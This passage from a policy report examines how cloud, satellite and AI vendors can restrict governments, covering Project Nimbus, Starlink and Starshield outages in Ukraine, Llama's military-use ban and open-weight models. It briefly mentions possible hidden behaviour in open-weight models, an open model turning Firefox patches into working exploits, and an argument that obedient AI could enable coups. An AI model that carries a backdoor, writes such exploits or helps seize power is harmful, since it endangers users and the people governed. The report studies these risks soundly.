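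Former US prosecutors told The Guardian that this could violate a company's duty to keep a court order secret, though other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials noted that the demands "might collide" with US law and leave a company to choose between the contract and its legal duties.

Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google said it was false to imply that it had done anything illegal, and that the idea of it evading its duties to the US government was "categorically wrong". Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it forces companies to break the law was baseless. Neither Amazon nor Google answered when the reporters asked whether it had ever made such a payment, so the evidence covers the contract's terms but not whether anyone has acted on them.

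The denials mostly address the payments, not the ban on suspending service. Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and the finance ministry confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" but will not disclose them. A finance ministry lawyer told reporters in 2021, when asked whether the companies could ever end the service, that under the tender requirements "the answer is no".

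### Comparing the two arrangements

Microsoft and the Nimbus companies both mainly rented Israel storage and computing power. They also supplied AI models for tasks such as transcription and translation, but the targeting systems described in press reports were Israel's own. This limits what we can learn from these cases about a company like Anthropic. A customer leaving a cloud company has to move its data, but it can buy nearly identical storage elsewhere. Replacing an AI model doesn't require moving data, but the customer has to find another model that does the job as well, which took the Pentagon most of a year.

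| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Data and servers | On Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and Ireland | In Google's and Amazon's data centres in Israel, under Israeli law |
| What the contract allowed | Use within Microsoft's standard terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians | Reportedly almost any use that Israeli law permits, with penalties for a company that suspends service |
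| How misuse came to light | Leaks to journalists, which Microsoft checked against its own records | Leaks revealed the terms; neither company has reported finding misuse |
| How fast the customer could move | Probably within weeks | No need to move while the companies honour the contract |
| What changed in practice | One unit lost some services, and defence work went to competitors | No restriction on Israel in the reports of October 2025 |

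Google and Amazon run the machines, so they could presumably still switch a service off, but the contract makes that expensive. If a newspaper reported that a military unit was keeping recorded calls on Google's servers in Israel, Google could confirm the amount of storage from its billing records, as Microsoft did, and ask the government to explain. If Google then closed the account, Israel could sue in its own courts and claim the penalties. The size of those penalties is secret, but the whole contract is small next to Google's revenue, so the company could perhaps afford to break it. Israeli courts could still issue orders affecting its staff and data centres in Israel.

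The location of the servers also affects how much legal pressure outsiders can apply. Microsoft had to worry about European privacy law because the calls were stored in Europe. Nimbus keeps the data in Israel, where European regulators have much less power, and the coded payments would warn Israel if another country's authorities obtained it. Google or Amazon would therefore face less legal pressure to act if it learned of misuse, though possibly still some. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer quoted by The Intercept, suggested that victims might sue Google if it knew or should have known that its software was contributing to serious crimes. Under that theory, Google's own warning about its lack of visibility could become evidence against it, but there is almost no precedent for holding a software supplier responsible.

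Israel had good reason to want protection from a sudden cut-off. A government that moves its tax records and hospital systems to a foreign company's cloud cannot let that company switch them off because its shareholders are unhappy. Many Israelis also saw Microsoft's decision as giving in to an organised pressure campaign, as Ynet describes it. But the usual democratic argument, that voters and courts, rather than suppliers, should restrain a government, is weak for the people in the Unit 8200 archive. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, and a contract that permits whatever Israeli law permits gives them little protection.

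A narrower contract could have kept essential services running without protecting every use. It might have guaranteed a year's notice before any civilian system went offline, while letting the companies close the account of a unit that broke their terms. Microsoft cut off one unit and kept serving the rest of the ministry, so this is technically possible. Israel had little reason to offer such terms in 2021, because two of the world's largest cloud companies were willing to sign broader terms.

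## Starlink in Ukraine: a company's control over a government at war

Ukraine, unlike Israel, had no time to write a contract to protect itself from being cut off. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it destroyed much of the country's communications network, and within days Elon Musk's company SpaceX was sending terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service. Ukrainian troops came to rely on them to talk to each other, aim artillery and fly drones. Critics of vendor refusals fear that a company able to refuse a government becomes an independent power, and Starlink supports that fear better than anything an AI company has done so far.

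A Starlink terminal is a dish about the size of a pizza box that exchanges data with satellites. SpaceX uses software to control where terminals work and how fast they can move before they lose the signal. Its engineers in California can change these limits remotely for terminals on a battlefield in Ukraine.

### The request near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive drone boats guided through Starlink. Starlink had no coverage near the coast, and Musk refused an emergency request from Ukrainian officials to provide it. Musk and his biographer, Walter Isaacson, agree on these facts.

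An excerpt from Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, said that Musk had secretly told engineers to "turn off coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast". Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything". Isaacson then posted that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage there. In a second post, reproduced by KRDO, he said he had mistakenly dated the policy to the night of the attack, and that Musk "now says" he had adopted it earlier and only reaffirmed it that night. The publisher promised to correct future editions, according to The Washington Times (2023).

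The Washington Post, which had printed an extract, said in a correction quoted by The Daily Wire that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near Crimea before the attack, but Musk says there was never any coverage to disable. Isaacson relied on Musk for when the policy began, so the corrected version depends heavily on Musk's account of his own conduct.

Isaacson told Fox News that he had the timing wrong but that it was "the same point", because Musk had still decided not to allow the attack (Fox News' *'Elon Musk' author clarifies claim on Ukraine strike*). But the timing matters, because withdrawing a working service during an attack would have been much more aggressive than refusing to extend it to a new area. Most companies would want the right to refuse to guide bombs into a harbour. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", as Fortune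 (2023) reported, and he feared that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Even by Musk's account, SpaceX had not told the Ukrainians where coverage ended, and they planned an attack assuming that it reached the target. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed the lack of service for the deaths of civilians and children, according to Snopes (2023).

### The shutdown around Kherson

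In July 2025 Reuters reported, in an investigation carried by Mint as *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, that Musk had ordered the shutdown late that month, while Ukraine was retaking territory in the south. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk province. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of the three. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and their hexagons went dark on the company's internal map.

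During the shutdown, Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with each other, surveillance drones stopped transmitting, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later took Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the shutdown seems only to have delayed the advance.

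SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any error. Musk had written in March 2025 that "we would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish why he gave the order, exactly when, or how long the outage lasted. Its three sources thought he was worried about nuclear retaliation, a worry that some senior US officials shared.

The outage is well supported, because people near the front described it and the press reported some of it at the time. The claim that Musk ordered it rests on three anonymous sources. SpaceX also had an innocent reason to restrict coverage near the front, since Russian troops could use captured terminals, and Ukrainian troops might advance past a boundary drawn to prevent that. This would explain why terminals failed to connect in newly liberated villages, but not the three sources' account of staff turning off terminals that were already working.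 Musk probably gave the order, but nobody has produced a document that proves it.

### Why SpaceX could do this

Ukraine had no other network to switch to, because Russia had destroyed or jammed the alternatives and no other company had a satellite constellation comparable to SpaceX's. If Ukrainian units had carried a slower backup, the same order would have been a serious nuisance, but they would have stayed connected.

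SpaceX also ran the service continuously, so it could cut off terminals already in use, whereas an arms maker can refuse to sell more shells but cannot disable those it has delivered. A Starlink terminal needs the company's satellites to function, and it works only while the company is willing to serve its location. Users may not know that an outage was deliberate. During the Kherson outage, troops could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, Russian sabotage or something else, and Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic and learned little.

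No public contract set out when SpaceX could cut coverage or how much warning it had to give. SpaceX had donated the first terminals, and countries including Poland, Germany and the United States supplied others. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that SpaceX had accepted Starlink's use for military communications but that using it for drone attacks broke the company's mainly humanitarian agreement with Kyiv (hirado.hu's *A SpaceX korlátozta az ukrán hadsereg hozzáférését a Starlink műholdas rendszerhez* (2023)). She would not describe the steps SpaceX had taken to prevent such uses, and an army can't plan around limits that its supplier keeps secret.

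Finally, Musk could make the decision alone. Some Starlink employees were shocked by his Kherson order, but they carried it out during a battle. Microsoft, by contrast, took fifty days to cut off Unit 8200, which at least gave other people a chance to find a mistake.

### The Pentagon becomes the customer

By October 2022 Ukraine had about 25,000 Starlink terminals, and Musk was asking the US government to pay for the service. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink for Ukraine but kept the terms secret. On 1 September it awarded a contract for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, with orders placed through an office of the US Space Force, according to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026), which cites a RAND report.

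Starshield refers both to dedicated satellites that the US government has bought, including a spy constellation, and to a communications service that uses Starlink's commercial satellites as its backbone. There are hundreds of Starshield satellites and about 11,000 Starlink ones, according to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*, and they pass data to each other by laser. Ukraine's troops use the communications service, so the Pentagon bought contractual rights over a network that SpaceX continued to run.

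This helped Ukraine only to a limited extent. The US government is the customer and gives Ukraine access on largely classified terms, as UA.News' *US Congressman Himes may not support SpaceX funding* (2026) reported. If SpaceX breaks the contract, Kyiv has to persuade Washington to complain.

The US government also worried about depending on SpaceX. The company had about $22 billion in federal contracts in 2025, when Musk fell out publicly with President Trump. Trump threatened the contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat, but it had already alarmed NASA's lawyers.

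### The slowdown of October 2026

Early in 2026 SpaceX used the same controls to Ukraine's benefit. Russian forces had begun mounting Starlink terminals on drones and flying them deep into Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry asked Musk for help, and within a week SpaceX was disconnecting any terminal in Ukraine that moved faster than 72 kilometres an hour (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026)). Ukraine's own fast drones then depended on Starshield, which did not have this limit.

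In mid-October Starshield terminals began to fail as well. A Ukrainian soldier from a drone battalion said his unit first blamed the weather, because ordinary Starlink was working. Starshield had begun cutting out above about 160 kilometres an hour, and nobody had warned the troops. Some units lost drones, worth millions of dollars in total. The limit affected both the fast drones Ukraine uses to strike Russian supply lines and those it uses to shoot down drones sent at its cities. Zelensky said the limit left Ukraine unable to stop the jet-powered version of Russia's Shahed drone.

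The timing made many people suspect a political motive. Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries, attacks he blamed for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. Musk wrote on 14 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. Two US officials and a Western official said the order had come from inside the White House (Military Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior official replied that the president had never made such a request.

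Other sources then blamed Musk. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported that he made the decision after several conversations with administration officials to understand the president's thinking. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the Pentagon had given no directive and that Starlink could enforce its terms of service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nobody in the government had asked for a change. Yet SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers that the White House ordered the restriction, according to a CNN source cited in Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026).

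These accounts may both be true. Musk could have learned what the White House wanted and acted on it without being ordered to. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that SpaceX afterwards sought a joint statement saying the two sides had coordinated (ČT24's *Zpomalit Ukrajině Starlink nařídil Musk, píše WSJ*). But this explanation is a guess, and no public document shows who decided.

On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister said that Starlink terminals were again working at speeds above 400 kilometres an hour (News' *Defending restrictions, Elon Musk says use of Starlink for offensive drone strikes* (2026)). The same day Musk wrote that Ukraine had violated Starlink's terms by using it for "offensive drone strikes to kill people", and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the previous week. He also wrote that the front line "would collapse immediately" without Starlink, and that this was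 not a threat (Rediff's *Ukrainian military used Starlink for 'killer' drone strikes, alleges Musk* (2026)).

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, found Musk's explanation strange. He said ordinary Starlink had been too slow for medium- and long-range strikes since February (Pitsuriak, *Musk said that Ukraine allegedly violated the terms of use of "Starlink"*). Musk's post was about the civilian service, so it did not explain why the military service had failed.

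On 12 November, Ukraine reported new limits on Starshield. SpaceX told Axios that it had changed nothing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026). On 24 November, Zelensky said that the limits continued, especially over occupied territory (UA.News' *Kwestia ograniczenia działania Starshield na Ukrainie pozostaje nadal nierozstrzygnięta*).

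#### What Congress has found out

Members of Congress from Silicon Valley wrote to the White House that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or the president had restricted an ally's communications, and that both possibilities were alarming (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). The effect on Ukraine was the same either way, but the two possibilities point to different faults in the 2023 arrangement. If Musk acted alone, the government's contract did not restrain him. If the White House gave the order, the contract had taken the power to cut Ukraine off away from Musk and given it to the US government, which had its own quarrel with Kyiv.

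Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk on 20 November that using commercial satellites for Starshield did not authorise SpaceX to make "unilateral changes to the service" (Himes (2026)). His claim is plausible, since federal contractors usually have to keep working during a dispute. But Hegseth's remark about terms of service suggests that the contract may give SpaceX some discretion. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons have asked SpaceX to preserve the contracts and its records of who changed the settings (Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026)).

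Senator Richard Blumenthal said that SpaceX's reply of 16 November left key questions open and included none of the records he wanted, and he set a new deadline of 4 January 2027 (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'*, 2026). Himes, who is due to become the committee's chairman in January, has threatened to withhold money for systems that SpaceX develops. When *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) described the options, Congress had imposed no such restriction, and it was unclear whether Himes had the votes. Cutting the money would also hurt the Pentagon, which is Starshield's biggest customer.

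### The search for another supplier

Governments could reduce SpaceX's power most directly by buying from another provider, but they have few alternatives yet. The main European one, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has about 600 satellites, against more than 10,000 for Starlink (Proto Thema's *Αγωνία στην Ουκρανία μετά την επίθεση Μασκ για το Starlink*). Its terminals are bulkier and use more power, which makes them harder to fit to drones. Starlink terminals can't connect to OneWeb, so Ukraine would have to replace thousands of them, as a satellite consultant explained in The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data*. The European Union already shares satellite capacity among governments through its Govsatcom programme, but Ukraine could not use that to control drones.

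The EU is planning its own satellite constellation, IRIS², with the first launches due in 2029. In August 2026 it agreed to expand the design from 282 satellites to 348. The Finnish company ICEYE and Nokia want to build systems that governments would own and control, with launches starting in 2028, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*. Until then Poland, whose foreign minister is one of Musk's loudest critics, will presumably keep paying about $50 million a year for Starlink in Ukraine.

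### When the vendor's own government intervenes

The US government was using Starlink for its own purposes long before the October slowdown. Six former senior officials told Reuters that both the Biden and Trump administrations had repeatedly asked Musk to turn the service on or off abroad (enikos.gr's *Starlink*). Biden's officials wanted it off for Iran-allied militias in Yemen and Lebanon, and on for people inside Iran. SpaceX could presumably have declined these requests, but a government can also give a company much less choice.

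In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk prosecution. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected after discussions with the court, but did not make clear whether Microsoft or the court had disconnected him.

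Microsoft's account and the report could both be true, because the court could have kept its service while one official lost his. But this offers foreign institutions little reassurance, since the court had not broken Microsoft's terms or been in a dispute with the company. Even a contract like Israel's, which penalises a supplier for suspending service, might only leave an American company to choose between paying the penalty and breaking American law.

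### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI model that runs on its vendor's servers closely resembles Starlink because the vendor can shut it off or degrade it at any time. A ministry in Warsaw or Kyiv would have to worry about the US government as well as the vendor. A model installed on the customer's network differs because the customer has a working copy.

| | Starshield in Ukraine | AI model on the vendor's servers | Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks |
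|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's control during use | Can limit or stop service remotely | Can limit or stop service remotely | None |
| If the supplier stops cooperating | Terminals lose their connection | Access ends | The installed copy keeps running, without new versions |
| What the supplier can observe | At least where a terminal is and how fast it moves | Requests and answers, unless the contract prevents it | Nothing |
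| Time to replace it | Years | Probably weeks or months | Most of a year |

The government's warning that Anthropic might disable its model during an operation describes SpaceX's position in Ukraine much better than Anthropic's. The Pentagon kept using Claude in a war for months after calling Anthropic a danger to military operations. Ukraine could not have kept using Starlink if Musk had wanted to stop it.

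A partial cut in service may be harder to detect with AI than it was with satellites. Ukrainian troops measured how fast their terminals could move before failing and worked out the new rule within about two days. A hosted model that became slightly worse at analysing intelligence would have no clear threshold to find, and its users might blame their own prompts for weeks. They could detect the decline by regularly running the same set of test questions.

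The speed limit also shows how crude a vendor's technical restrictions can be. SpaceX could see that a terminal was moving fast, but could not tell from its speed whether the drone carrying it was about to hit a Russian depot or protect an apartment block. An AI vendor that filters requests would have similar trouble telling what a list of coordinates was for.

SpaceX now also supplies AI to the Pentagon through xAI's Grok, and the public doesn't know whether Musk could interrupt Grok on classified networks. A foreign government that wants the protection the Pentagon had with Claude needs a copy of the model on its own computers, and American companies have so far been reluctant to give anyone the weights of their best models.

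## Published weights: Llama and the limits of a licence

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. It has no technical control over a downloaded copy, only a licence that bans military use.

### Meta's terms

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. Read literally, these terms covered nearly everything a defence ministry does, so Anthropic's two prohibitions were narrow by comparison. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban and adds another on removing the model's safety measures, so an army that retrained Llama 4 to refuse less would break both.

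The policy is part of the licence. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), Meta may terminate the licence over any breach, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same clause. But Meta has no way to check whether a user has deleted the model. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs. The policies give an email address for reporting violations.

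### Llama in Chinese military research

On 1 November 2024 the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that researchers tied to China's army had built a military tool on Llama. Six researchers from three institutions had published a paper that June about the tool, called ChatBIT. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The team took a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue, so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions.

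The paper claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how the team had measured this. Nobody outside China knows whether the army ever used ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records a drop in the ocean next to the trillions of words and word fragments in most models' training data. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were adapting Meta's model, and Meta had already done the expensive part of building it. Still, a small model from 2023 was probably not much use to military commanders.

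Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at a state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. Another paper described its use in "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and help police make decisions. Meta's terms are weaker on policing than on war. The Llama 3 policy forbids collecting sensitive information about people without the rights and consents "required by applicable laws", which would do little to restrain police in a country whose laws let them collect whatever they want.

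Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang reported no attempt by the company to terminate the licence. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, later cited ChatBIT as a reason for governments to watch military uses of open models more closely, and noted that Meta's ban was still hard to enforce. Meta would have had even less evidence of the use if the researchers had not published their work.

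### What a lawsuit could achieve

If Meta had tried to enforce its terms against the Academy of Military Science, it could have sent a letter ending the licence, which the academy could have ignored. Under the licence, disputes go to California courts, but foreign governments are generally immune from being sued in American courts, with exceptions such as commercial activity. Meta might have argued that the academy waived this immunity by accepting the licence. Even if Meta had won, the academy probably owns nothing in California that a court could seize.

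The licence itself might not be enforceable either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that model weights may not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, though no court has settled the question. Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law, and American courts are often sceptical of terms that users had no real notice of. A researcher who copied the weights from a colleague, for example, may never have seen Meta's terms.

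An American agency would be easier to sue but would risk only small damages. Bitmanagement won little from the Navy even though its software was sold commercially. Llama is free for almost everyone, so a judge would struggle to calculate damages for a breach.

Meta's ban mattered most to organisations that meant to obey it. A defence contractor such as Lockheed Martin has substantial assets that a court could seize, and lawyers who read licences. Before November 2024, the ban probably kept Llama out of some American military projects, while the Chinese researchers used it without permission.

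### The exception for the United States and its allies

Within days of the Reuters report, Meta lifted the ban for its own government. Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and named fourteen partner companies. One of them, Scale AI, was adapting the model to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents.

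Meta had probably been preparing this for some time, since fourteen partners are hard to line up over a weekend. But it also had a reason to want the US government's goodwill, because American officials and experts were arguing about whether companies should publish powerful models at all. Meyer (2024), writing in Fortune on 5 November, thought Meta might struggle to convince the government that a truly open standard served national security.

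Meta soon extended the exception to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, and said it would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government" (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). In both announcements, Meta made governments responsible for using Llama ethically and within international law, which is close to the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic later refused.

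Meta did not change the public text of the policy for everyone else, though it considers requests from other government agencies case by case. Defence ministries in Brazil and France can download the same file, but only France has Meta's permission.

### What other open models forbid

Most developers of open models set fewer conditions than Meta did. Chae and colleagues studied the 500 open-weight models most downloaded, as of January 2026, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 21.2% came with a usage policy. Another 61.4% were released under permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which were written for ordinary software and allow almost any use.

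A developer can't easily add a ban on certain uses to a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0. The licence grants broad rights for any purpose, so a separate policy that forbids some purposes conflicts with it, and Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail. Alibaba's Qwen models have this problem. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for them on its website, but neither the licence nor the documentation that comes with the models mentions it.

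| Model family | Where the limits appear | Military use | Developer's response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | In the licence | Banned, except for governments Meta has approved | Terminate the licence |
| DeepSeek, under its own licence | In an attachment to the licence | Banned | Restrict use |
| Gemma (Google) | In a separate policy tied to the terms of use | No specific ban listed in the review | Restrict use |
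| Qwen (Alibaba) | On a website, beside a permissive licence | No specific ban listed in the review | Warnings or removal |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | None in the licence | No ban in the licence | None under the licence for a forbidden use |

DeepSeek's clause is striking because the company is Chinese and the clause would apply to China's army as much as to America's. It probably covers only some of the company's models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classes the weights of the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted. Even where the clause applies, DeepSeek would be taking a considerable risk by trying to enforce it against its own government.

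Meta has now moved to a permissive licence. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, called the terms "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Meta wants to win developers back from Chinese rivals, and a long list of forbidden uses does not help. Apache 2.0 has no such list, so an army does not need an exception to use Muse Glimmer.

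### How open models weaken a refusal

A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to let a government use its model, but it can't stop that government from downloading someone else's. When the Pentagon banned Claude, other vendors had already agreed to replace it. If they had all refused as well, the Pentagon could still have used open models, and the effect of the refusals would have depended on how much worse those models were.

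In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. If open models kept trailing the best closed models by an average of four months, an open model as good as the best closed model of early March would be published around the beginning of July, about two months before the deadline. The Pentagon may not have needed to wait that long, since the version of Claude on its networks was probably older than Anthropic's newest.

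The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. On that estimate, the equivalent open model would arrive between a few days and about a month after the deadline. A vendor's refusal matters more in fields like this, where its lead lasts longer.

This calculation includes only the wait for a good enough model. Even with replacement vendors ready, the Pentagon needed most of the year to move its classified work. Switching to an open model would have required the same changes to software and routines, and Pentagon staff or a contractor would have had to do the work that a vendor's engineers normally do.

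Security approval would be harder still, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. The Pentagon would have good reason to reject a Chinese model for planning strikes, even on an air-gapped network, because the weights could contain hidden behaviour. In Epoch AI's data, China's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI published in August 2025, scored 140.8. Anthropic's strongest model at the time of the ban, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155.3. That is 14.5 points above gpt-oss-120b, a gap nearly twice the average lag.

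That gap may be closing. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta has said it will also release a version of Muse Spark 1.2 openly. The original Muse Spark scored 155.1, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6. If the open version is as good, the Pentagon could download an American model roughly as strong as the best one Anthropic was selling when the dispute began.

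An average score is also a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. An open model might match Claude at writing code and do much worse at reading intercepted messages in Farsi. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They thought nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, although it had done well on tests.

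Finally, the government has to supply the computers. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes, so a single copy needs a server with several AI chips, and thousands of analysts would need many such servers. A classified data centre can't quickly rent more machines. Muse Glimmer needs only about 30 gigabytes at the same precision, but a small model is less capable.

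These obstacles matter less for some of the misuse that worries people most. Last year's models may be good enough to summarise the posts of forty protest organisers and match their names to addresses. Offensive hacking is harder, but open models can now do some of that too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once. A police force would not need any AI company's permission to break into a journalist's laptop this way.

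### Governments that run their own models

Armed forces already use open models. Kaplan describes a US Army pilot project that combined AI with virtual and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs. The Pentagon's agreement with Nvidia covers Nemotron models, whose weights Nvidia publishes. The Pentagon could presumably avoid that agreement's civil liberties terms by downloading the public versions under their ordinary licence. How much the Pentagon uses these models is secret.

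Governments have legitimate reasons to want published weights. A health ministry that runs its own model does not have to send patients' records to a supplier. It can train the model further on its own files and keep using a trusted version for years. Small countries have the most to gain. After what happened to Ukraine's satellite terminals, a Polish defence minister might accept a model four months behind the best available if no foreigner could cut it off.

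Holding the weights also makes a model easier to examine. The agency can run as many tests as it likes and study the model's internal activity. If an official denies someone a visa on a model's advice, an auditor can put the same question to the same version a year later, whereas a vendor may have retired a hosted model by then. Outside researchers can also look for faults in the published version.

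Even after inspecting an open model, a ministry may not be able to tell whether its refusals to answer certain questions came from its developer or from another company's model. Many open models were trained partly on the output of other companies' models, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way.

Grogan expects classified AI to diverge permanently from commercial AI and develop abilities the public cannot see or measure. Once an agency has retrained a public model on secret files, outside researchers can't test the version the agency uses.

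## Whether companies should hold this power, and who would check them

No company can object when a government runs a published model on its own computers. Companies that keep their weights private can still object, at least before they sign a contract, but people disagree about whether they should. The case for letting them starts with how governments have abused their power in the past and how much help they needed to do so.

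### The case for letting vendors refuse

In the 1960s the FBI's COINTELPRO programme targeted Martin Luther King Jr. and the groups around him. Brown (2026), in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat now*, writes that the FBI used surveillance to intimidate and weaken the civil rights movement as well as to learn its plans. Agents had to follow people, listen to tapes and type reports, and any of them could have refused or disclosed what they were doing.

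Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this argument to soldiers. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, but plotters still needed troops who would follow them. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI systems trained to obey one person could replace those soldiers, along with the civil servants who might otherwise strike or leak.

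That argument is about AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots well enough to replace infantry. Nobody has such systems yet, though the Pentagon plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The use of AI for government office work is a nearer concern. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them selectively. A tax agency that can examine only one charity in a hundred has to choose carefully, but if a model could read every charity's accounts, the agency could probably find some technical fault in each one that had criticised the president.

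But the human reluctance that AI would remove was never a very strong check. FBI agents carried out COINTELPRO for about fifteen years, and it ended only after burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971 and sent them to newspapers.

Supporters of a vendor check also argue that the law has not kept up with AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon nominees at a hearing that Congress had given them "really no law" on using AI, according to Newswav. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, though the law is much less clear when an agency buys the data.

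Congress has been slow to act even on older kinds of surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, which also picks up Americans' messages. A vote to renew it stalled in the summer of 2026, and in October Brown was still urging Congress to pass a bipartisan bill to reform government surveillance. Richman (2026) reports in *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI* that a witness from the digital rights group told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without clear safeguards. But legislators sometimes leave a practice legal on purpose, and a vendor can't easily tell whether they have done so or are just slow to act.

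Courts also have trouble checking secret programmes. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had collected their messages. Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents that revealed how the surveillance worked.

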